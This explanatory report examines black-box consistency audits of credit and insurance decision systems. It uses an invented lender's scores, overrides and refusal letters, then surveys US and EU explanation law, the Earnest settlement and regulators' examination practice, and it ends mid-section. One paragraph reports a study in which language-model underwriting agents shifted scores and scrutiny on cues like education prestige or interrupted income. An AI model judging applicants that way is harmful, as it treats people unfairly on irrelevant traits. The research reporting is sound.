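# Black-box consistency audits as a regulatory tool for deployed decision systems

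## The parts of a decision system and the three comparisons

A decision system is the whole process a company uses to turn an application into an outcome, including its statistical models, its fixed rules and the staff who handle cases by hand. Lenders use these systems to decide who gets a loan, and insurers use them to decide whom to cover and what to charge. The system normally gives each applicant a risk score, which is a number expressing expected default, loss or some other risk, and then produces a decision. When the decision goes against the applicant, US law generally also requires an adverse action notice, a letter giving the main reasons.

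A consistency audit checks whether the score, the decision and the stated reasons agree. For a loan, the auditor checks whether an applicant with a high enough score got the money and whether the factor cited in the decision letter lowered the score. The auditor takes no position on whether the company should have made the loan.

In principle, black-box access is enough for such an audit. The auditor gets the inputs, the outputs and the company's records, but not the code or the parameters (the numerical weights inside a model). A regulator can request this material more easily than the model itself. Banks often buy models from vendors, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, tells its examiners in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) that vendors sometimes will not share key formulas or program code.

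### One application, from form to letter

Suppose a woman applies to an online lender for a personal loan. She and the lender are both invented.

The lender first checks her form against its knockout rules, which are fixed conditions, as a recent bankruptcy might be, for which it refuses an applicant whatever the score. The order of these steps varies between companies. Earnest Operations, a student lender, settled with Massachusetts while denying the state's allegations. The Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the company describes three stages of automated underwriting, with knockout rules at the first two.

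She passes, and a model scores her. In the simplest kind of model, a scorecard, each answer on the form and each entry in the credit report earns a set number of points, and the points add up to the score. According to the FDIC, common factors include past credit performance, current debts, the length of time a person has used credit and time with the current employer. She gets 571. An average applicant who only just passes at this lender gets 600. Of the 29-point difference, 22 points come from her short time in her job, 3 from her debts, 2 from her payment history and 2 from the age of her credit. The lender is using the just-passing applicant as a baseline, a set of reference values it compares with hers to find out why she scored low. A machine-learning model's score can seldom be divided among factors so neatly, because the effect of one factor can depend on the value of another.

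The system then compares her score with the cut-off, the score at which the outcome changes, which this lender has set at 600. The cut-off is a business choice. Managers weigh the revenue from extra approvals against the extra bad loans, and they change it when their appetite for risk changes. If the lender lowered it to 570, she would pass with the same score. The FDIC adds that a bank may keep several cut-offs for different populations, or send a band of scores to manual review. An auditor who wants to know whether 571 should have led to a refusal therefore needs to know which cut-off applied to her that day.

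Staff can override the system by making a decision that departs from what the score and the cut-off imply. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), whose text dates from March 2007, distinguishes low-side overrides, where staff approve someone who fell short of the cut-off, from high-side overrides, where they refuse someone who passed. Some overrides rest on information that the model did not have, others on a special policy for certain kinds of application, and others on an employee's judgment alone. Some lenders now leave little room for overrides. Upstart, a US lending platform, reported in early 2026 that more than 90% of its loans were fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart. That figure covers only loans, so it excludes applicants who did not receive one.

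Nobody overrides the score of 571, so the lender refuses the applicant and sends her the notice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes sample reasons from the form that US regulation supplies, including "unable to verify income", "length of employment" and "no credit file". Her notice lists length of employment but does not say how long she would have needed to be employed. The paper attributes this imprecision to the fact that such reasons come from law, not computer science.

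### A quarter at the invented lender

The remaining calculations use the same lender, and all its figures are invented. It receives 10,000 applications in one quarter. Knockout rules lead to 1,000 refusals. The model scores the other 9,000 applications, of which 5,400 reach the cut-off of 600 and 3,600 do not. Staff then refuse 180 applicants who reached the cut-off and approve 90 who did not.

| Path through the system | Approved | Refused |
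|---|---|---|
| Knockout rule, no score | 0 | 1,000 |
| Score of 600 or more, no override | 5,220 | 0 |
| Score of 600 or more, high-side override | 0 | 180 |
| Score below 600, no override | 0 | 3,510 |
| Score below 600, low-side override | 90 | 0 |
| Total | 5,310 | 4,690 |

Each of the 4,690 refusals produces a notice. (The example ignores pricing. A real lender may also owe a notice to someone it approves on worse terms.)

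The FDIC manual gives formulas for the override rates. The high-side rate is 180 overrides divided by the 5,400 applicants above the cut-off, or 3.3%. The low-side rate is 90 overrides divided by the 3,600 applicants below it, or 2.5%. Neither rate looks alarming. The manual sets no threshold for concern, though the FDIC regards a high volume of overrides as "equivalent to having no cut-off score".

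Of the 4,690 refusals, 3,510 happened because the applicant's score fell below 600. The other 1,180, about a quarter, came from a knockout rule or a member of staff. If the lender's software writes every notice by looking up what lowered the applicant's score, about a quarter of the refusal notices take their reasons from the wrong source, even if the software explains the score correctly.

### Three comparisons

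**Score with decision.** For each of the 9,000 scored applicants, the auditor checks whether the lender's decision followed from the score and the cut-off in force at the time. The decision follows the cut-off in 8,730 cases and departs from it in 270. Lenders deliberately allow overrides, so a departure is not necessarily a fault, but it needs a record of who made it and why. Without that record, the auditor cannot tell a considered exception from a software error. The 1,000 knocked-out applicants have no score, so the auditor can only check that the knock-out rule existed and that the applicant met its condition.

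**Reasons with score.** The auditor asks whether the factor in the notice moved the score in the direction claimed. If it did, the stated reason is faithful to the score. The auditor can check this with a counterfactual test, which changes one input, holds the rest fixed and measures the change in the score. Giving the refused applicant the baseline's length of employment raises her score from 571 to 593, which supports the reason in her letter. If the letter had cited her payment history instead, the same test would have moved the score by only 2 points, and the auditor would have grounds to doubt that payment history was a main reason for her score.

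None of this requires looking inside the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight published tests of faithfulness in a common mathematical form, and all eight use only the model's scores for the original input and for altered inputs. An auditor who can get altered applications scored could therefore run tests of this kind. The paper also proves that some of the tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, which makes it hard to choose among them.

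**Reasons with decision.** Length of employment counted against the applicant, but correcting it alone would have raised her score only to 593, still 7 points short of what she needed to get the loan. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance whether a stated reason must be capable of changing the outcome or need only have contributed to it.

The problem is clearer when a decision was based on something other than the score. One of the 180 people whom staff refused above the cut-off scored 640, and an employee turned him down because nobody could confirm his income. The software then generated his notice from the model and gave length of employment as the reason, because he had lost more points on that than on anything else. That reason is consistent with his score but unrelated to his refusal, so he will wait until he has been employed longer when he should be looking for his payslips.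 Staff can make the same error when they choose the reason themselves. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest's employees picked another reason from a drop-down menu when the true one was missing.

Research on explanations tends to overlook this. In their case study of adverse action notices, Shanklin and colleagues consider only refusals made by a model and its threshold, and they note in a footnote that they exclude human intervention. That is a sensible way to study a model, but at the invented lender it would cover only 3,510 of the 4,690 notices.

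The mismatch rate is the share of checked cases in which two of the three outputs disagree. It is better to report a separate rate for each comparison than a single total, because the remedies differ. A missing override record suggests a problem with the lending staff, while a letter citing a reason that didn't affect the score suggests a problem with whatever generates the letters.

### Consistency is not accuracy or fairness

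Accuracy concerns whether the score predicts its intended outcome, here default. A score can rank applicants correctly by risk and still give the wrong odds. *CredWise* (2026), a paper on a research prototype for credit decisions, also draws this distinction. In an FDIC example, a bank expects 1 bad account in every 20 at a certain score, based on the chart supplied with the score, but finds 5 in every 20.

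The FDIC describes FICO scores, the best-known credit scores in the United States, as ranking people by their likelihood of falling seriously behind on payments within 24 months, so fully checking those predictions takes two years. Even then, the results cover only people who got credit, and modelers have to infer how refused applicants would have repaid. A consistency audit avoids both problems because the score, the decision and the reasons all exist on the day the decision letter goes out, especially for refused applicants.

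Fairness concerns whether the system treats people justly across groups, such as those defined by race or sex. Any one of the three properties can fail while the other two hold:

- Consistency alone fails when a lender with well-calibrated scores and even-handed decisions sends out letters that blame income for refusals that were really due to short employment.
- Accuracy alone fails when 5 in 20 borrowers default where the lender expected 1, at the same rate in every group, although each decision followed the cut-off and each letter gave the true reason.
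- Fairness alone fails when a lender predicts default correctly, sticks to its cut-off and explains itself truthfully, but relies on a factor such as the applicant's college that shuts out one racial group far more than others without a good enough justification.

In practice the properties overlap, most of all at the overrides. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* treats frequent overrides as a sign that a lender's scoring system and credit policies don't match, and warns that the way lenders use overrides could amount to unlawful discrimination. Suppose the invented lender's staff gave nearly all of their 90 low-side approvals to men. Each approval could have a signed and dated explanation and pass the comparison of score with decision. Somebody would see the pattern only by sorting the 90 approvals by sex. That is a fairness test, though it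 would use the records collected for the consistency audit.

Decisions alone also don't reveal everything about how a system treats people. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026), teams of language-model agents, with roles such as credit analyst, risk officer and borrower advocate, judged 24,000 simulated credit applications. The researchers held the financial fields fixed and varied other cues about the applicant. Signs of a prestigious education shifted qualification-related scores, but approvals differed little. Hints of an interrupted income were associated with lower intermediate scores and extra scrutiny. Because the applicants were simulated and the underwriters were language models, the results don't show how often this happens at real lenders. But they are a reason to collect the scores as well as the decisions, whichever property one is testing.

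The invented lender should already have the scores, the cut-off, the list of knockout rules, the override log and copies of 4,690 letters, which are most of what the three comparisons require. Could a regulator make the lender hand these over and submit to the comparisons, and what would the regulator learn?

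## What the law says an explanation must match

A regulator can hold a lender to account for inaccurate refusal letters only where the law specifies what the letters must match. Laws differ considerably on this. US credit law requires the stated reasons to match the factors the lender actually used. Insurance law focuses more on when a notice is due, Colorado's new statute requires an explanation of the automated system's role, and European law requires an explanation of how the system used the person's data. Auditors in Denver and Vienna would therefore run different comparisons on the same refusal.

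### Credit: reasons from the part of the process that refused

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the federal statute against discrimination in lending. In 1976 Congress amended it to require lenders to explain refusals. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, the applicant is entitled to the specific reasons. The lender can state them in the refusal letter or tell the applicant that she may ask for them.

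Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons in the letter to be specific and to be the principal ones. A lender can't simply cite its internal policies or tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. If the invented lender wrote only that its applicant scored 571 and needed 600, the letter would break the rule even though it was accurate.

The official commentary, the government's interpretation of the regulation, matters most to an auditor. It requires reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which makes comparing reasons with scores a legal test as well as good practice.

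The commentary also covers decision systems with several parts. Its basic rule is that the reasons must come from the part the applicant failed. If she failed the model, the reasons must come from the model's factors, and the lender may not leave out a principal factor because it would look odd to her. The commentary's example of such a factor is the age of the car she wants to buy. If she passed the model and an employee then refused her, the reasons must come from what the employee considered. If her score fell in a middle band and staff refused her after a manual review, the reasons must come from both the model's factors and what staff considered. If she was refused under a knockout rule, which the commentary calls automatic denial, the lender must name the factor that triggered the refusal.

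These rules cover every refusal at the invented lender. If its software takes every reason from the model, up to 1,180 letters are unlawful because the refusals came from a knockout rule or from staff. A few of these letters may be correct by chance, where the factor that lowered the score most was also the employee's reason for refusing. The letter to the man who scored 640 breaks the commentary's rule even if the software explains his score accurately, because an employee refused him over his unconfirmed income.

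A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The official commentary discourages giving more than four reasons, as more are unlikely to help. Under the commentary, lenders may also choose among methods for picking the principal reasons out of a scoring model. The standard does not require that fixing the stated reason would have got the applicant the loan. The letter to the woman who scored 571 is lawful because short employment was the main factor lowering her score, even if longer employment would not have got her the loan.

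Lenders often take the wording of their explanations from the sample form in an appendix to Regulation B. Under the same appendix, checking the closest reason on the form does not satisfy the rule when the real reason is not listed. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest did roughly this.

Courts have made this comparison by hand. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), a car lender had refused a man credit and told him that his credit references were insufficient. The evidence showed that the lender's real objection was his short credit history. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held the notice inadequate and criticized the lender for relying on the sample checklist. The judges compared the notice with evidence of the lender's actual reason, as a consistency audit would, but for only one decision. This took a lawsuit and an appeal, which few people refused a car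 loan will pursue.

### The credit score has its own list of factors

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs credit bureaus and the companies that use their reports. When a lender refuses an applicant partly because of a credit report, it must name the bureau. Since 2011 it has also had to disclose the numerical credit score it used, the range of possible scores, and the score's date, source and key factors.

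The definition of a key factor is more exact than anything in Regulation B. Key factors are the elements that adversely affected the applicant's score, listed in order of their effect on it. The lender gives at most four, plus the number of recent credit inquiries if that was also a key factor. An auditor who can get altered applications scored can test whether each factor lowered the score and whether the order is right.

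All of this concerns the credit score, not the decision. Suppose the hypothetical lender had considered a bureau score as well as its own. Its letter to the applicant might then list payment history and age of credit as key factors for the bureau score, but give length of employment as the reason for the refusal. Bureau scores don't normally use length of employment, so the two lists would differ, though both could be correct. An auditor who compared them would wrongly record a mismatch.

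Applicants can sue under ECOA, as Fischl did, but most courts have read a 2003 amendment to the FCRA as leaving enforcement of its adverse action duties to government agencies. A wrong list of key factors will therefore usually go unpunished unless an agency looks for it.

### The withdrawn guidance and the rule of 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, issued two circulars on AI and adverse action notices. The first, from May 2022, dealt with lenders who say their models are too complex to explain. The bureau held that a lender that cannot give specific and accurate reasons for a decision may not use the model to make it. The second, from September 2023, concerned the sample form. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of her spending, the bureau thought that "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and that the lender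 should name the behavior that led to the cut.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute, section 1002.9, the commentary and the appendix all stayed in force. Withdrawing the first circular changed little, because the existing duty to state the factors actually scored has no exception for models that make this hard. Withdrawing the second changed more, because although its warning about ticking the nearest box is still in the appendix, its requirement of finer detail is harder to find in the regulation. A lender that gives "purchasing history" as a reason today has a better argument that this is specific enough than it had in 2024.

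In April 2026 the bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Under that doctrine, a practice can be discriminatory because it falls harder on one group, even if it looks neutral and nobody intended the effect. The November 2025 proposal behind this change also covered statements that discourage people from applying and special purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for disadvantaged groups. It did not cover Section 1002.9, and the duty to give reasons has not changed.

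The change does alter the relative value of the two kinds of check. If a model relies on the applicant's college and this shuts out one racial group, Regulation B no longer supports a challenge based on the effect alone. But if college was a principal reason for a refusal, the lender must still name it in the letter. A consistency audit would reveal the factor, and people could then argue about it under whatever law remains, including state law.

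### Insurance: when a notice is due

The FCRA also covers insurers. An insurer that refuses cover or charges more, wholly or partly because of a credit report, must send a notice. But it isn't obvious what "more" means for a new customer, who has no earlier price to compare.

In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the rate an insurer offers must be compared with the rate it would have offered had it ignored the customer's credit history. GEICO, one of the insurers in the case, had given a customer the price he would have got with a neutral credit score, so it owed him no notice, even though better credit might have earned him a lower price.

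Suppose an insurer charges $900 to drivers with excellent credit and $1,050 when it leaves credit out of the calculation (the neutral rate). It must send a notice to a driver who pays $1,200 but not to one who pays $1,050, even though excellent credit would have saved the second driver $150. The Court made this counterfactual test part of the law, and an auditor could repeat it for every policy in a sample. The test's weak point is the neutral rate. If the insurer puts it at $1,200 instead of $1,050, the insurer no longer has to notify the driver who pays $1,200, so the auditor has to check how the insurer calculated the rate.

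The federal notice identifies the bureau that supplied the report and explains how to dispute it, but doesn't have to give reasons. The duty to disclose a credit score also fits insurers poorly, because the statute defines that score by reference to loans and credit behavior, while insurers' scores generally predict claims. Many states fill part of the gap with some version of a model act from the National Council of Insurance Legislators, which requires an insurer that acts on credit information to give up to four main reasons.

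New York's Department of Financial Services, the state's insurance regulator, went further in a July 2024 circular letter on AI and outside consumer data. Regulators use circular letters to explain to companies how they read existing law, so the letters have less standing than a statute. Under the 2024 letter, an insurer that refuses or limits someone's coverage, or charges them more, must give details of all the information behind the decision, including its source, and can't leave out details on the grounds that the algorithm belongs to a vendor.

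A requirement to state "all" reasons is harder to audit than a requirement to state the "principal" ones. An auditor can check that a stated reason mattered by changing one input, but to check that the insurer left nothing out, she first needs a complete list of the system's inputs and then has to vary every one.

### Colorado from January 2027

The newest American duty comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026. It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, and replaces a 2024 act that the state never put into effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The law covers lending, insurance, housing, employment and several other fields, wherever an automated system's output materially influences a decision about a person.

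Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the company must send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used. The company must tell the person about the right to correct wrong data, which does not cover scores, and the right to have a human reconsider the decision where commercially reasonable.

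Colorado requires the letter to describe how the decision was made, including the system's role, which gives auditors something new to check. A federal notice can be correct about length of employment without mentioning a model. In Colorado, an auditor can compare the letter's description with the lender's log. If the letter describes a review by an employee but, according to the log, nobody opened the file, the letter is false even if the reason it gives for the decision is correct.

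The statute itself doesn't require companies to give reasons. It leaves the details to rules, and the first draft of those rules did require reasons. The August 11 version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required a company to state its principal reasons specifically and accurately, name any automatic-denial factor, and disclose the person's score if the score was among the principal reasons. A company that couldn't explain its principal reasons accurately would not have complied, a standard close to the one in the CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular.

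The August draft was looser than federal law on one point. It accepted "credit score and length of employment" as a specific enough explanation, but under Regulation B a lender can't explain a refusal by saying that the applicant failed to reach the lender's own qualifying score.

The department revised the draft before adopting the rules on November 19, so the August wording is evidence of what it wanted but may not be what binds companies in January. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, objected to the October version. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) opposed a provision that would let people obtain their final score on request, arguing that competitors or fraudsters could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates.

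Crenshaw's other main objection bears directly on consistency audits. The October draft presumed that a system had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed its output and the output was consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw replied that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same answer independently. He is right that agreement between score and decision doesn't prove that the score produced the decision, and auditors should keep this in mind. But a presumption only determines who has to provide the evidence, and the company has it.

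The adopted rules keep a presumption. Staney (2026), writing about recruitment in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes a version that depends on whether the company reviewed a score or recommendation before or during the decision. To rebut it, the company needs evidence of what else the reviewer looked at, how much time she had and whether she had authority to disagree. A good override record contains these facts. The man who scored 640 is an awkward case because an employee presumably saw his score before refusing him, even though the score pointed towards approval.

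The Colorado act lets lenders use one notice for both federal and state law, but in practice they must add the state's required information to the federal notice they already send. In the August draft's example, a lender that refuses a personal loan could rely on its ECOA notice for the reasons and add the information about the system and the applicant's rights. The American Financial Services Association, which represents consumer lenders, described pairing the federal notice with a separate Colorado disclosure as the least burdensome option, but still asked for nine to twelve months to prepare (AFSA, 2026).

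For an ordinary loan refusal, Regulation B will likely still govern the reasons a lender must give. Colorado adds more where federal law requires no notice. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection. The August draft gave the example of a bank that sends a card debt to collectors because a system predicts that the customer won't pay.

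The act covers insurance but treats it much more lightly. Insurers subject to an older Colorado statute on algorithms and outside data count as compliant with the act in their insurance business. According to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Notice of Adoption*, the regulation for life, car and health insurers sets requirements for governance and risk management. These requirements concern a company's internal controls, not whether a particular customer's letter is true. The insurance commissioner may write rules on notices under the act but doesn't have to.

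For three years, companies must keep the records reasonably necessary to show that they complied. The act lists version identifiers and changelogs as examples of what a company using a system may keep, but it doesn't mention individual scores or override records. Without those, a lender would struggle to prove what role its system played. The act leaves the lender to decide whether to keep them, and a lender that decides wrongly might find out only when someone asks for proof.

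Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the office must offer a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting, if it thinks a fix is possible, though it can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. Applicants get no new right to sue. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. Crenshaw quotes a letter in which the department promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". With those resources, nobody is likely to check ordinary refusal letters for honest mistakes unless the companies do it themselves and hand over the results.

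California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. A company must disclose, on request, the system's output about a person and how it used that output, so in principle an applicant could compare the score with the decision herself. But as Zweifel-Keegan explains, the rules apply only where the system substantially replaces human decision-making, and they do not cover insurance. The underlying privacy statute also exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

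### The European Union: the procedure actually applied

European law regulates explanations through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Anyone subject to such a decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have clarified what these rules mean in practice.

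The first ruling, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked for an explanation, SCHUFA gave the score and an outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that only the bank had made a decision.

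How strongly a lender draws on a score is a question of fact, which an auditor can investigate by comparing scores with decisions. If the invented lender had bought its scores from a bureau, the auditor could report that 8,730 of 9,000 decisions, or 97%, followed the cut-off. The Court set no percentage. Crenshaw's point about correlation applies here too, so the figure would be more persuasive with evidence that staff seldom looked at anything else.

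In the second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit check found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. Neither a formula nor a description of every technical step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be acceptable to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome.

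Under that suggestion, the woman who scored 571 would receive a different letter. US law requires no more than "length of employment" as the reason, but an explanation of the kind the Court described would have to state that an average time in her job would still have left her at 593. To reach exactly 600, she would have needed the baseline values for all four factors. The auditor would then check the reason against both the score and the decision, which is a stricter test and probably more useful to the applicant.

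The Court also held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. The Colorado act is less strict, letting a company withhold a trade secret from the consumer as long as it tells her so. The European rule is much better for a regulator considering an audit, because the authority can see the information even when the applicant cannot.

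Article 86 of the EU's AI Act separately gives a person adversely affected by a decision the right to have the company explain the role of a high-risk AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that set prices or assess risk in life and health insurance. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so in credit it will matter most where the GDPR right does not apply because a human takes a real part in the decision.

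Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but that year EU legislators postponed the core rules for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2, 2027. The postponement covers the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but the right it grants depends on that classification and can hardly operate before the classification takes effect. December 2027 is therefore the realistic start date for lenders and insurers.

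| Duty | Object checked | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B: specific principal reasons | Stated reasons against the factors used by the part of the process that refused | Federal agencies; applicants can sue |
| FCRA: credit score and key factors | Disclosed score and ranked factors against the score the lender used | Mainly federal agencies and states |
| FCRA after *Safeco*: notice of a higher premium | Premium charged against the premium without credit history | Mainly federal agencies and states |
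| New York circular: all information behind an adverse decision | Stated information and sources against everything the insurer used | Department of Financial Services |
| Colorado SB 26-189: the decision and the system's role | Description in the letter against the record of how the decision came about | Attorney general only |
| GDPR: the logic involved | Explanation against the procedure actually applied to the person's data | Data protection authorities and courts |
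| AI Act, Article 86: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Explanation against the decision process | National market surveillance authorities, for banks usually the financial supervisor |

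## Regulators' existing powers and cases of cross-checking

Several US regulators already compare companies' reasons, scores and decisions with one another, though they don't call it a consistency audit. Supervisors do it in examinations, inspections that require no suspicion of wrongdoing. State attorneys general do it in investigations, which usually start from a suspicion and often end in a settlement. The fullest example so far came from an investigation. Mortgage lenders also have to report scores, decisions and reasons to the government every year.

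### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to end an investigation into how it approved and priced loans. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) focuses mostly on the possible harm to Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. But if the allegations are right, comparing Earnest's scores, decisions and reasons would probably also have revealed inconsistencies.

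Earnest's models gave each applicant a score that recommended approval or refusal and, for approvals, an interest rate. Only a senior credit officer or a committee was supposed to approve exceptions, but the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that ordinary underwriters overrode the models until 2018, on both approvals and prices. They worked from a five-page list of factors with no instructions on how to weigh them. For example, an underwriter could offer someone with a job at a top law firm better terms than the score implied. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. Earnest had no written policy for exceptions and did not routinely record them, so an auditor could not have found out why staff departed from the models.

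Employees sometimes picked substitute reasons for Earnest's refusal letters because versions of their drop-down menu lacked factors that the models used, such as school rank and degree type. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the scoring model had refused the application, without any insight into that model.

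One of the educational factors in Earnest's models was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The state alleged that this factor penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. If the menu of reasons had no entry for this factor, an applicant who lost points over her college would have received a letter giving a different reason, and would have had no grounds to suspect that her college mattered. The inaccurate reason could also have hidden possible discrimination.

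Under the settlement, Earnest must keep the following for each application, in an accessible format:

- the inputs
- the model's prediction
- how Earnest used the prediction
- whether it approved the application, and at what price
- for loans that went ahead, whether the borrower fell behind or defaulted

It must also keep an inventory of its models, with their parameters and the dates they were in use, and a similar inventory of its knockout rules and their thresholds. It must document its underwriting decisions, including those made by staff, and keep the documentation for four years. For refusal letters, it needs methods for validating each reason on every notice.

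With records like these, an auditor could run nearly all the checks described for the invented lender. The per-application list leaves out the stated reasons, but Earnest can hardly validate every notice without keeping the notices. The settlement goes beyond a consistency audit in one respect, by also requiring methods to ensure that Earnest uses interpretable models, whose workings people can follow.

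Earnest does the checking itself, though it can choose to hire an outside reviewer. It had 180 days to review its compliance, 90 more to correct any problems and another 60 to report to the state, so its first report was due by about June 2026. Annual reports follow for three years. The state can ask for the raw data on Massachusetts customers and repeat the checks, but isn't required to.

### Examiners at the CFPB

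The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes examinations of car lenders whose credit models sometimes used more than a thousand variables. A lender with that many inputs needs a method for choosing the few to list in its letter to the applicant. After the model produces a score, some lenders estimate how much each input contributed to it.

Examiners found that the lenders hadn't done enough to ensure that their choice of reasons complied with the law, and hadn't validated that their methods produced accurate reasons. The examiners directed the lenders to test and validate those methods. The lenders then updated their policies and submitted reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing when the bureau published its findings.

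These findings show that the lenders did not know whether their letters were accurate, but the bureau did not report how many of the letters were wrong. The number of lenders is also unclear, because the bureau uses the plural even when a finding concerns only one company, to protect companies' identities.

The instruction to validate a method is narrower than the Massachusetts requirement to make every notice checkable. Suppose the invented lender tested its reason-picking software on the 3,510 applicants it refused because of their scores, and the software passed. The lender would have validated its method, but only a check of individual notices would find the errors in the other 1,180, which went to applicants refused for other reasons.

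According to the same publication, the bureau's staff produced alternative versions of credit card lenders' scoring models, using the same machine learning algorithms, and found that most could reduce racial disparities while predicting about as well. This probably took far more access than a black-box audit needs, and the bureau evidently had the legal authority to obtain it.

Far fewer such examinations take place now. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 1, 2026) that the bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations after changing its priorities in 2025 and 2026, and has conducted fewer since. The bureau has also started only one enforcement case, whereas it used to start between 8 and 56 a year. Its staff shrank by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026.

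The bureau resumed examinations in spring 2026. *US consumer watchdog examiners adopt lighter touch amid pressure and threats* (Gillison, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the bureau selected roughly 70 companies for the year, about half the usual number. More than half of the spring examinations ended in an expedited review, meaning that examiners found at most minor lapses. Such reviews used to be rare, and the bureau is supposed to choose the companies that pose the highest risks, which makes it less likely that the companies were simply behaving well. Gillison's sources say the new leadership made clear that thorough scrutiny was unwelcome.

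It is hard for outsiders to tell whether examiners still ask lenders to validate their reasons, because the bureau did not answer GAO's questions about trends in its supervision. Past findings have also become harder to consult. *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports* (Berry, 2026) describes the removal of more than a decade of guidance and public records from the bureau's website. Lenders used such supervisory reports to learn what examiners looked for.

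### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report, writes that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI, including its use in lending, in every routine bank examination. For the most part, they are gathering facts rather than requiring particular practices.

In November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI (OCC, 2026). Following a recent executive order, it calls the technology "super intelligence", but the term covers the same systems that federal law defines as artificial intelligence, so it can include an ordinary credit model. The framework covers credit decisions and groups sixteen topics under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It suggests classifying a system by the consequences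 of failure, the authority the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight. Under this approach, a simple program that can start payments may pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

The OCC's framework creates no new duties for banks. It sets no enforceable standards, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC also doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

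A footnote further limits the framework's relevance to credit scoring. The framework applies mainly to generative AI and AI agents. For other models, including most that score loan applicants, the footnote refers examiners to the agency's separate guidance on model risk. The OCC updated that guidance in April 2026 and stated that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism".

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework ignores the risk of AI models refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) quotes one of its directors, Evan LeFlore, asking how a bank that can't explain a refusal can call its processes credible. The criticism is a little too broad. As Morrison Foerster's summary notes, the framework acknowledges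 that AI can make outcomes harder to explain, and it leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged. But LeFlore is right that it gives banks a lot of room to decide how to handle outcomes that are hard to explain.

An OCC examiner who discovers that a bank never tested its reason-picking software would find it hard to object based on the model guidance alone. But Regulation B requires accurate reasons, so she could object to letters that give wrong ones. She would need evidence about actual letters, which a consistency audit would supply.

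### Comparing the files of similar applicants

Bank examiners have compared lenders' reasons with their decisions for decades when looking for discrimination. The federal agencies' 2009 *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* explain how. Examiners choose a type of loan, a period and two groups of applicants, such as women and men. They then pull the files of women the lender narrowly refused and men it narrowly approved.

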